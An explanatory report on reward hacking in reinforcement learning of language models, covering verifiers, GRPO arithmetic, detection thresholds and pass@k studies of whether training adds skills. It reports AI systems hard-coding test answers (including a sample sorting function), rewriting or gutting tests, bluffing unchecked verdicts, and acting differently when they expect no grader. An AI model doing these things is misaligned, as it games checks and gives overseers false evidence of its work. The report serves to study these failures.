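# Whether an AI trained for a score learns the skill the score is meant to measure

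## What a score, a skill and a reward are

In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the AI so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Developers use this method to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, better at mathematics, programming and many other tasks. They want the model to gain an ability, but the procedure adjusts it according to its score, and a model can sometimes raise its score without acquiring the ability, or without using an ability it already has.

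Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. Ten tests sit in a file that the model can open. Each test pairs a list with the same list in order, for instance [3, 1, 2] with [1, 2, 3]. The model earns a reward of 1 if its function passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise. It can write a real sort, which compares the numbers and moves them into order. It can also copy the ten answers out of the file:

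```
answers = {
    (3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3],
    (9, 4): [4, 9],
    # eight more
}

def sort_list(numbers):
    return answers.get(tuple(numbers), numbers)
```

Given an eleventh list, this function returns it unchanged. On the ten tests it does as well as the real sort, and both get a reward of 1.

Real AI systems have behaved much like this example. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by simulated evolution. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hard-coding test cases (writing the expected answers into the program) among the things current AIs routinely do.

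### Reward, policy and verifier

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. By the end of pretraining, a capable model can already write a working sorting program. The term "base model" means the model as it was before the reinforcement learning being discussed.

A "policy" is the same model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and training changes those probabilities. If asked for a sorting function, the model might write a real sort with probability 0.7, a table of stored answers with probability 0.1, and something broken with probability 0.2.

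An episode is a series of actions that share one reward. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. In the sorting task, the episode runs from when the model first reads the request to when it hands in the function. The model gets one number at the end for everything it did in the episode, including opening the test file if it did that.

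A score is the number or pass/fail result recorded during training or testing. It is called a reward when training uses it to make the behaviour that earned it more or less likely. A test given after training produces a score but not a reward, because the result isn't used to change the model.

The verifier is the program or model that checks an output and returns the reward. Here, it is the script that runs the ten tests. Training a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. An older method used a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a simple function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

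Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the objective of RLVR like this:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r]\right], \qquad r = V(x, y) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here x is a prompt drawn from the training set D, y is the model's output, θ stands for the model's parameters, π_θ is the policy those parameters define, and V is the verifier. The model answers each prompt and gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The goal of training is to find the parameters that maximize the average reward.

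Because r is only ever 0 or 1, the average payment is simply the probability of passing. The policy described above scores 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 on the sorting prompt. A policy that always writes a real sort scores 1, and so does a policy that always stores the answers. The output y enters the formula only through V(x, y), so if the verifier returns the same value for two outputs, J does not distinguish them either. (How training then comes to favour one over the other is a matter of arithmetic, which the next section works through.)

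Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how. A designer who dictated the method would rule out better methods that nobody had thought of. But when the objective leaves the method open, an AI can also meet it by recalling stored answers.

The reward scheme varies between real training runs. *X-Coder* (2026) trains a model on competitive-programming problems and sets the reward to the fraction of tests passed, so a program that matched seven of ten stored answers would receive 0.7.

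The "grader" is whatever the AI believes is judging its output, in training, in testing or in use. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give as examples a reward model during training, the scoring process of an evaluation, and a monitor that watches the model once people are using it. The grader may differ from the verifier. For example, a model might write a proper sort because it expects an engineer to read its code, when in fact only the ten tests will run.

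### When success counts as a skill

A skill is the ability that the designers want the score to measure. An AI that has the skill should still succeed when features irrelevant to the task change, such as which lists it has to sort or how the user words the request. If ten new lists replace the original ten, the program that really sorts still passes, while the table of stored answers fails.

Psychologists have long worried that a test may not measure what it is meant to measure. They say that a test has construct validity if it does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this criterion to benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare language models.

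Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man called Kevin who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen every one of them before and memorised its label. His perfect record is evidence that he can recognise these vases, but not that he can detect a forgery.

To catch such cases, they propose a test with two conditions. An output counts as aimed at the task only if it changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If the prompt also told it to reply 57 whatever the question, then changing 23 to 24 leaves the answer at 57, and the first condition fails. If the prompt told it to pick a random number between 50 and 60, then replacing the plus sign with "plus" may well change the answer,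 and the second condition fails. The model wasn't adding in either case. On their account, a model has the capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is aimed at the task.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) expresses a very similar idea statistically. It counts a capability as present when performance, averaged over many questions and prompt wordings, stays well above a baseline and holds up under minor changes to either the questions or the wordings.

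The usual way to apply this to code is to keep some tests hidden. *X-Coder* reports a review of 700 of its trained model's attempts at programming problems. Of these, 56 had memorised sample answers written into the code, and four more returned a constant or a crude guess. Of those 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test. The one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm and did not need its stored answers.

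It matters whether a test is of the function or of the model that wrote it, because the table of stored answers cannot sort but the model very possibly can. Harding and Sharadin distinguish competence from performance. If Kevin can spot forgeries, he does not lose that ability when the room is badly lit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* similarly separates latent capabilities, which a different prompt or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire. A failed hidden test therefore shows that the model did not use the skill on that occasion. Finding out whether it has the skill requires testing the model under other conditions.

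The definition leaves open which features are irrelevant, and deciding that isn't always easy. For example, it's unclear whether a function that sorts whole numbers but fails on fractions has the skill of sorting. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant, and that it is hard to say how much a question must be reworded before an AI can't answer it from memory.

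The definition also leaves open whether the AI understands what it is doing. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Block describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour, an enormous but finite list. Each time the person types something, the machine looks up a conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking when they drew up the list.

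A table for sorting short lists of digits would be a small version of Block's machine. There are 111,111 lists of at most five single digits, counting the empty one, and a table that held the answer for each would pass every test within that range. Harding and Sharadin accept that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries. This report defines skill the same way, so the full table has the skill of sorting these short lists. Whether it has anything worth calling understanding is a separate question, which tests of behaviour alone will not answer. Harding and Sharadin suggest that such questions may require looking at the computation inside the model.

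### Shortcuts and reward hacking

A shortcut is a strategy that earns the score without using the skill. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies one that closely resembles the stored answers. Models are given descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and have to state a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed each train's direction by name, as in "train0 is eastbound". A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right label accepts such a list. The paper therefore adds a second check, in which the trains get new names and everything else stays the same. A real rule still passes, so an answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the second.

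A shortcut is sometimes the only way to get the score, because a faulty test can give a correct program 0. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. Nine of the problems had bad tests, which rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on four of those nine and on about one of the other 145.

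Reward hacking means earning high reward by a shortcut the designers did not intend. The literature also has stricter definitions, which don't all cover the same cases. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward function, which expresses what the designers want, with the proxy used in training. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, two genuinely different reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant, giving the same reward whatever happens.

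*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as a policy trained on the proxy doing worse by the true reward than the base policy did. If the base model usually wrote a real sort and the trained model stores answers, the trained model is hacking. Storing answers would not count if the base model could not sort at all, because it would make nothing worse. The broader definition used here counts both cases, since the designers wanted a sort and rewarded something else.

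### What training can leave behind

After training, the model passes the ten tests. At least four different things could lie behind that.

| What training left behind | The ten tests | Fresh lists, when the AI expects them to count | Fresh lists, when it expects nobody to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill, used generally | passes | passes | passes |
| A shortcut | passes | fails | fails |
| The skill, used only where the AI expects reward for it | passes | passes | no guarantee |
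| A skill that covers part of the range | passes | passes on that part | passes on that part |

The last row is a less clear case. Suppose a function tries every possible order until it finds the right one, but returns the input unchanged if the list is long. A computer can try all 3,628,800 orders of ten numbers, but twenty numbers have far too many. The function does sort short lists, so if all ten tests use short lists, it passes them by actually sorting.

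Gabor and colleagues call such programs heuristic solutions and distinguish them from hard-coded answers, though they grant that heuristic solutions could be seen as a best effort. Among the 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025) hard-coded answers on 2.1% and wrote heuristic solutions on 20.7%. Codex did each on 0.7%, and Google's Gemini CLI did neither. New tests reveal a partial skill only if they cover the part that is missing. In three cases, Claude's heuristic passed the hidden tests because the problem's tests as a whole covered the possible inputs poorly.

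The third row requires an AI that can do the task but doesn't always do it. Block distinguishes capacities from dispositions, and argues that a machine could be intelligent yet not disposed to act intelligently, for instance because it believes that doing so is not in its interest. For language models, the belief that matters is about the grader. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They treat it as dependent on context, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but never in ordinary chat. A model can also store answers out of habit, without thinking about a grader, which would be a shortcut without reward-seeking.

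A passing score therefore leaves two questions open. The first is whether the model learned the skill, part of it, or a way around it. The second is whether the model uses its abilities to do the task itself or to win the grader's approval. Testing the function on new lists helps answer the first question. It provides little evidence on the second as long as the AI expects somebody to grade its work, because an AI whose goal is to sort well and an AI whose goal is to please a grader who rewards good sorting will write the same function.

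An AI might pursue reward intrinsically, as an end in itself, or instrumentally, as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Many authors, including Højmark and colleagues, write "terminal" instead of "intrinsic". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, also uses "terminal", but applies the distinction to the human goals that a reward function is supposed to express. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both motives, because under oversight both make the AI's behaviour depend on what it thinks the grader rewards.

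## How reward selects between a skill and a shortcut

Training selects between a skill and a shortcut indirectly, by scoring individual outputs and shifting the model's probabilities a little after each batch. Which strategy becomes dominant depends on how often the model uses each one and how often each one passes.

### What one update does

RLVR often uses a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which belongs to a family known as policy-gradient methods. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it into four steps. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt. The verifier scores each of them. The procedure then subtracts the group's average score from each output's score, and usually divides by the standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become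 more probable and those with a negative advantage less so:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)$$

Here G is the number of outputs, A_g is the advantage of output y_g, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make y_g more probable.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the sorting function. Seven try to sort the input, and four of those pass while three fail because of a bug. The eighth copies the answers out of the test file and passes. Five of the eight passed, so the average score is 0.625. Leaving out the division, each passing program has an advantage of 0.375 and each failing one an advantage of −0.625. The program that copies the answers gets the same push as each working sort. But the advantages of the seven sorting attempts add up to −0.375,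 because the three failures outweigh the four passes. After this update the model is a bit more likely to copy the answers and a bit less likely to try to sort.

The update, like the objective, depends only on the score. It doesn't require the model to know about the reward or want it, and on one view reward shapes a policy without becoming the policy's goal.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) compare a case where every accepted answer is correct with a case where some are not, using the same verifier and training algorithm. They prove that the whole training record (prompts, outputs, scores, probabilities and gradients) has the same distribution in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record therefore can't tell the cases apart, however detailed the logs are. An engineer who reads the outputs often can, but only by using knowledge of what a correct answer looks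 like.

### A model with two strategies

Suppose the model can do some type of task in only two ways. The skill passes with probability s, and a shortcut always passes. Let p be the share of outputs that use the shortcut. A simple update rule, the exponentiated gradient, multiplies each strategy's probability by e raised to the learning rate times its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Rad and colleagues derive this rule by finding the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy.

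The rescaling affects both strategies equally, so it cancels out of the odds of shortcut against skill:

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + \eta\,(R_{\text{shortcut}} - R_{\text{skill}})$$

The shortcut's log-odds therefore grow at each step by the learning rate times the difference in average reward. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the shortcut starts at 1% of outputs, or log-odds of about −4.6. If the skill succeeds 60% of the time, the difference in reward is 0.4 and each step adds 0.2, so the shortcut reaches half of all outputs in about 23 steps. If the skill succeeds only 10% of the time, each step adds 0.45 and the shortcut reaches half in about 11 steps.

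In the 60% case, average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 over those 23 steps, while the share of outputs that solve the task by skill falls from 59% to 30%. The reward curve does not show this decline. According to Moya and colleagues, correctness falls while reward rises whenever the growing share of errors among accepted answers removes more correct answers than the rise in acceptance adds.

### How good a check has to be

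If a check catches the shortcut with probability d and gives it no reward when it does, the shortcut's average reward drops to 1 − d. The shortcut becomes less common only if this is less than the skill's average reward, s, so d must exceed 1 − s.

| Skill's success rate | Steps for an unchecked shortcut to go from 1% to half | Share of shortcuts a check must catch to shrink them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92 | more than 10% |
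| 60% | 23 | more than 40% |
| 30% | 14 | more than 70% |
| 10% | 11 | more than 90% |

A check that catches 80% of shortcuts is more than enough when the skill succeeds 60% of the time. The shortcut falls from 1% of outputs to about 0.01% in 23 steps. When the skill succeeds 10% of the time, the same check only delays the shortcut, which still receives an average reward of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the skill, and reaches half of outputs in 92 steps.

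So hard tasks need better checks, but Rad and colleagues expect test suites to cover less as programming problems get harder. Still, a check doesn't have to be perfect. In this model, it is enough that the skill earns more reward than the shortcut. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise points out that reducing a rich objective to a simple score does not by itself prove that reward hacking must occur.

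Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the threshold almost directly in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one of their tasks, a language model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which earns reward without being checked. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, the rate at which the model's counterexamples work. They predict that honesty survives if pr/b is greater than 1. With r = 1 and b = 1 − d, this is the condition derived above.

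The experiment had seven conditions, which covered two code models, a set of logic puzzles and a maths task where the model could answer "I don't know". No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, defined as 20% or fewer honest verdicts. Six of the conditions also had a pr/b ratio, between 0.60 and 0.95, at which every run collapsed. The models were small and there were only one to three runs at each of those ratios, so the threshold's location is approximate, but its existence seems well supported.

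In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) varied how much reward the skill earned. They gave two small models write access to the function that tests their code. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but mostly failed because the new tests still contained checks that their solutions couldn't pass. From about step 10, they began solving the problems instead. At about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back. Wu and Tang then capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to the shortcut, as the two-strategy model would predict.

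Other experiments also link harder tasks to more use of shortcuts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that reward hacking began about 70 steps later on an easy dataset than on a hard one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that shortcuts became more common as difficulty increased for most of the models and games it tested.

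The threshold applies to the shortcut's acceptance rate, not the verifier's overall error rate. Rad and colleagues treat all wrong answers as one group and show that training drives them out as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Random errors then only slow training down. But a shortcut has its own acceptance rate, which can differ from the group's. In the example with a 60% success rate and no check, about 41% of outputs are wrong at the start if the stored answers count as wrong, and the verifier accepts only one in forty of those. Despite this low error rate, the shortcut takes over half the outputs in 23 steps.

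In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They trained models on sums of decimals with a verifier that also accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like code, followed by a made-up result, and their true accuracy fell to nearly zero. This kind of collapse could happen even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Random verifier errors at moderate rates only delayed training.

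### Where real training departs from the model

The two-strategy model holds the skill's success rate fixed, although training is meant to improve it. Bottman and Oblomkov describe training as a race in which the bluff crowds out honest attempts while the remaining attempts improve. On the easier of two sets of logic puzzles, four runs started just below the threshold, at a ratio of 0.95. Honest verdicts dropped to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the success rate of honest attempts had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised the ratio above 1.

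The comparison runs replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The average reward started out the same as with the real checker, but it didn't rise as the model improved. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a real checker survived and two were undecided. Chance also affected the outcome, since two runs at a ratio of 0.93 looked alike for 30 steps before one recovered and the other didn't.

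An update on one prompt also changes what the model does on others. Rewarding the answer "correct" on functions that are correct makes the model more likely to give that answer everywhere, including on buggy functions. Both code models' rates of honest verdicts therefore fell nearly to zero at a ratio of 1.25, well above the threshold, and were still recovering when training ended. Training one of the models on buggy functions alone prevented the drop, but nothing then rewarded it for recognising working code, and by step 30 it called every correct function buggy. Too large a reward for finding bugs had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the two models ended up calling about half of the correct functions buggy.

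Plain GRPO amplifies rare strategies more slowly than the exponentiated gradient does. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, it multiplies the change in log-odds by p(1 − p), where p is the shortcut's share of outputs. This factor is about 0.01 when the share is 1% and 0.25 when it is half. Applying it to the example, again without dividing by the standard deviation, increases 23 steps to about 540 and 11 steps to about 240. The shortcut still takes over in both cases, but developers have much longer to notice it.

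A model can also use the shortcut and the skill in the same output, which harms accuracy less than using the shortcut alone. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the models put that word first and then mostly did the sum correctly. Their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with a sound verifier, but it didn't collapse.

A model that adopts a shortcut may still retain what it knew. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to detect whether it represented a puzzle's goal as provable. In ten collapsed models, the classifier's scores still separated provable puzzles from unprovable ones well, even though the models had largely stopped giving the honest verdict.

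### Strategies the model never tries

Training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. A run of 1,000 samples has about a 90% chance of missing a strategy with a probability of 1 in 10,000 (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). Egashira and colleagues drew 256 outputs at each step, so 1,000 steps would produce such a strategy about 26 times. A strategy with a probability of 1 in a billion would almost certainly not appear in those 1,000 steps. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a strategy whose probability starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

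Reward can reinforce a shortcut, like a skill, only if the model sometimes produces it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's flaw exploitable only when the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough to reinforce it. A badly flawed verifier may therefore do no harm to a model that never triggers the flaw, but a lot of harm to a later model that does.

The limit affects difficult skills more, though. A shortcut that always passes earns reward the first time the model tries it. If the model tries a skill once in 10,000 outputs and passes one time in ten, only one output in 100,000 is a rewarded example of that skill. A run of 1,000 samples then has a 99% chance of containing none.

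If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the update does nothing. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reported this problem in a system that generates its own programming tasks. Of the task-selection rules it tested, favouring the hardest tasks hurt performance the most, because the model failed every attempt at the near-impossible ones. Tasks that the model solves about half the time produce the largest updates.

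Pretraining makes useful outputs common enough to reinforce. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible in natural language, where a model chooses among about 40,000 tokens at every step. Pretraining data includes many sorting programs, and presumably some hard-coded answers, so a base model starts with a probability well above zero of producing either.

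### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, are much more optimistic about what reward can produce. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs perception, memory and enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess. In a rich environment, maximising the reward requires these abilities, so nobody has to reward them separately.

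Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a system that learned Go with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier Go research had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and AlphaZero learned all of them from that single signal. Go is an ideal case in the two-strategy model because the rules determine who won. No shortcut can earn the reward for a win without winning, and the skill can spread even if its success rate starts low.

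Silver and colleagues also argue that the choice of reward may not matter much. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might eventually have to understand tides, use tools or found a company. But suppose the device that counts the pebbles registers the same pebble every time it passes. Silver and colleagues are describing behaviour that maximises reward, and the agent may then earn more by moving one pebble back and forth than by doing any of those things. A richer environment requires more abilities, but it can also offer more ways to earn the reward without them.

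Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the kitchen robot in Silver and colleagues' example could maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Somebody therefore has to supply constraints from outside, and more of them as the robot becomes more capable. A defender can answer that the reward can include these constraints. In the example, a person occasionally inspects the kitchen and would presumably object to finding it empty. Glukhov replies that this only moves the intelligence into whoever designs the reward. That seems correct, and the detection threshold roughly indicates how much the designer has to get right. The objection doesn't refute the hypothesis for environments where the skill earns the most reward.

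Glukhov also doubts that trial and error is a practical way for a robot to learn some lessons, such as not breaking the crockery, since it would have to break a lot of it. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and concede that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. This matters in practice because an agent can fail to find a skill through exploration even when the reward strongly favours it.

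A related argument is that even a training task with a poorly chosen reward will tend to strengthen general abilities, such as reading carefully, planning and noticing one's own mistakes, because they improve almost any score. Fooling a good verifier may also take considerable ability.

The two-strategy model supports part of this. If careful reading raises the success rate of both strategies, training favours careful reading whichever strategy is ahead. But that doesn't show which strategy the model will use, and the same run could make a model both more capable and more inclined to cheat. The argument also fails when the shortcut is easy. Copying ten answers from a file takes very little ability, and once every output passes, there are no differences in score to learn from. Egashira and colleagues saw this with a verifier that accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50 it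 was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving well below the level reached with a sound verifier.

Han and colleagues want reward to play a larger role in training because, they argue, predicting the next token lets a model rely on surface patterns (such as an equals sign tending to follow a plus sign and a number) without learning to add. They also suspect that starting with next-token prediction confines later reinforcement learning to strategies close to those in the training text. To test this, they trained Go-playing models on a small 9×9 board. A model trained by reward alone won every game against one that had only imitated experts. It also won 66% of games against a model that had imitated experts and then learned from reward with a mild penalty for departing from the imitated play, and 92% when the penalty was stricter.

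The penalty would be easy to drop in Go, where they say reward hacking isn't possible. But they concede that without such a constraint, reinforcement learning after pretraining tends to make language models produce gibberish that still raises the reward.

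## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or makes existing ones more reliable

Reward can only strengthen outputs that a model already produces, so reinforcement learning might make a model more reliable at what it could already do without teaching it anything new. If a base model solves certain problems once in fifty attempts and the trained version solves them half the time, an ordinary test with one attempt per problem will record a large gain. That gain could come from reliability alone, so researchers give both models many attempts at every problem to see whether the trained model can solve any that the base model can't.

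### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. At k = 1 it equals average accuracy. Drawing exactly k answers per problem would give a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate this for each problem:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

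The denominator is the number of ways to choose k answers from the n, and the numerator is the number of those choices in which every answer is wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k = 3, then 56 of the 120 choices contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.49 here and tends to be too low.

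A trained model can have a higher pass@1 than its base model but a lower pass@k when k is large. For example, if a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. If training then produces a model that solves 70 of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other 30, its pass@1 is 42%, but its pass@128 is only 70% because extra attempts don't help with those 30. The base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at about 60 attempts. Training has made the model far more reliable on 70 problems, but it no longer solves the 30 others that it used to solve occasionally.

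### The base model as a ceiling

Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared each of four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with a version trained on maths problems using GRPO. The models gave up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks, which ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school contest. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

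They also followed one 7B model through training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, with 821 others held back as a test:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
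| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems quadrupled, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell by three points there and by five on the test problems. The loss is small next to the gain, and it didn't appear on another benchmark, MATH500. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on that benchmark, all six finished slightly above the base model's 96.2% at pass@256. Their data better support the claim that training barely increased the share of problems the model could solve than the claim that training reduced it.

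The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. Of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses could inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would hit the right one at least once about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for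 the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained one.

They then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for more likely text. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, which suggests that the base model would readily write similar answers. However, this analysis covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Averaging per token can also hide a large difference in the probability of a long answer. If the trained model makes every token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more probable than the base model does, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more probable.

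Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model along the whole pass@k curve, so pass@k can show when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mostly selects among reasoning paths the base model already has, and suggested that training with many turns of interaction might do more.

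### Counting only sound reasoning

The hand check covered few problems, and a larger automated check gave a different result. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of reasoning several times.

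On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which the base model couldn't have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model needed only a few tries, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

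Wen and colleagues also give a reason to expect sound reasoning to spread. They assume that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Training then favours sound reasoning, just as it favours a skill that earns more reward than a shortcut. This doesn't imply that the model will learn any reasoning it never produced before.

Both checks tested whether a model has at least one sound chain for a problem, and their results conflict. Yue and colleagues read the chains themselves, but only for a handful of problems and mostly for smaller models. Wen and colleagues covered far more but relied on a judge that makes mistakes, though they confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. A judge that is itself a reasoning model might also be more likely to accept reasoning in a style like its own. The result on the 2025 AIME still provides better evidence about hard, unfamiliar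 problems.

### Combining simple skills

Public benchmarks make it difficult to know what a base model could do before reinforcement learning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing new skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave the functions meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts marks around each letter, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»".

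Llama 3.1 8B first generated practice answers with the function definitions in view, then trained on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what each function name meant. In a second stage, it trained with reinforcement learning on nested functions, such as func_15(func_16("aab")), and was rewarded for the right final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

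| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on four nested functions also rose, from 1% to around 15%, although training had never gone beyond two. On one- and two-function problems, the trained model's lead shrank as k grew, which matches the earlier findings. On harder problems it widened. With five functions, the lead was 4 points at k = 1 and about 25 points at k = 1,024. The mistakes changed too. Before this training, the model mostly ignored the nesting or misread it. Afterwards it never ignored it, and most of its failures were slips inside a single function. (The ability even helped with number puzzles, provided the model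 already knew the basic arithmetic steps.)

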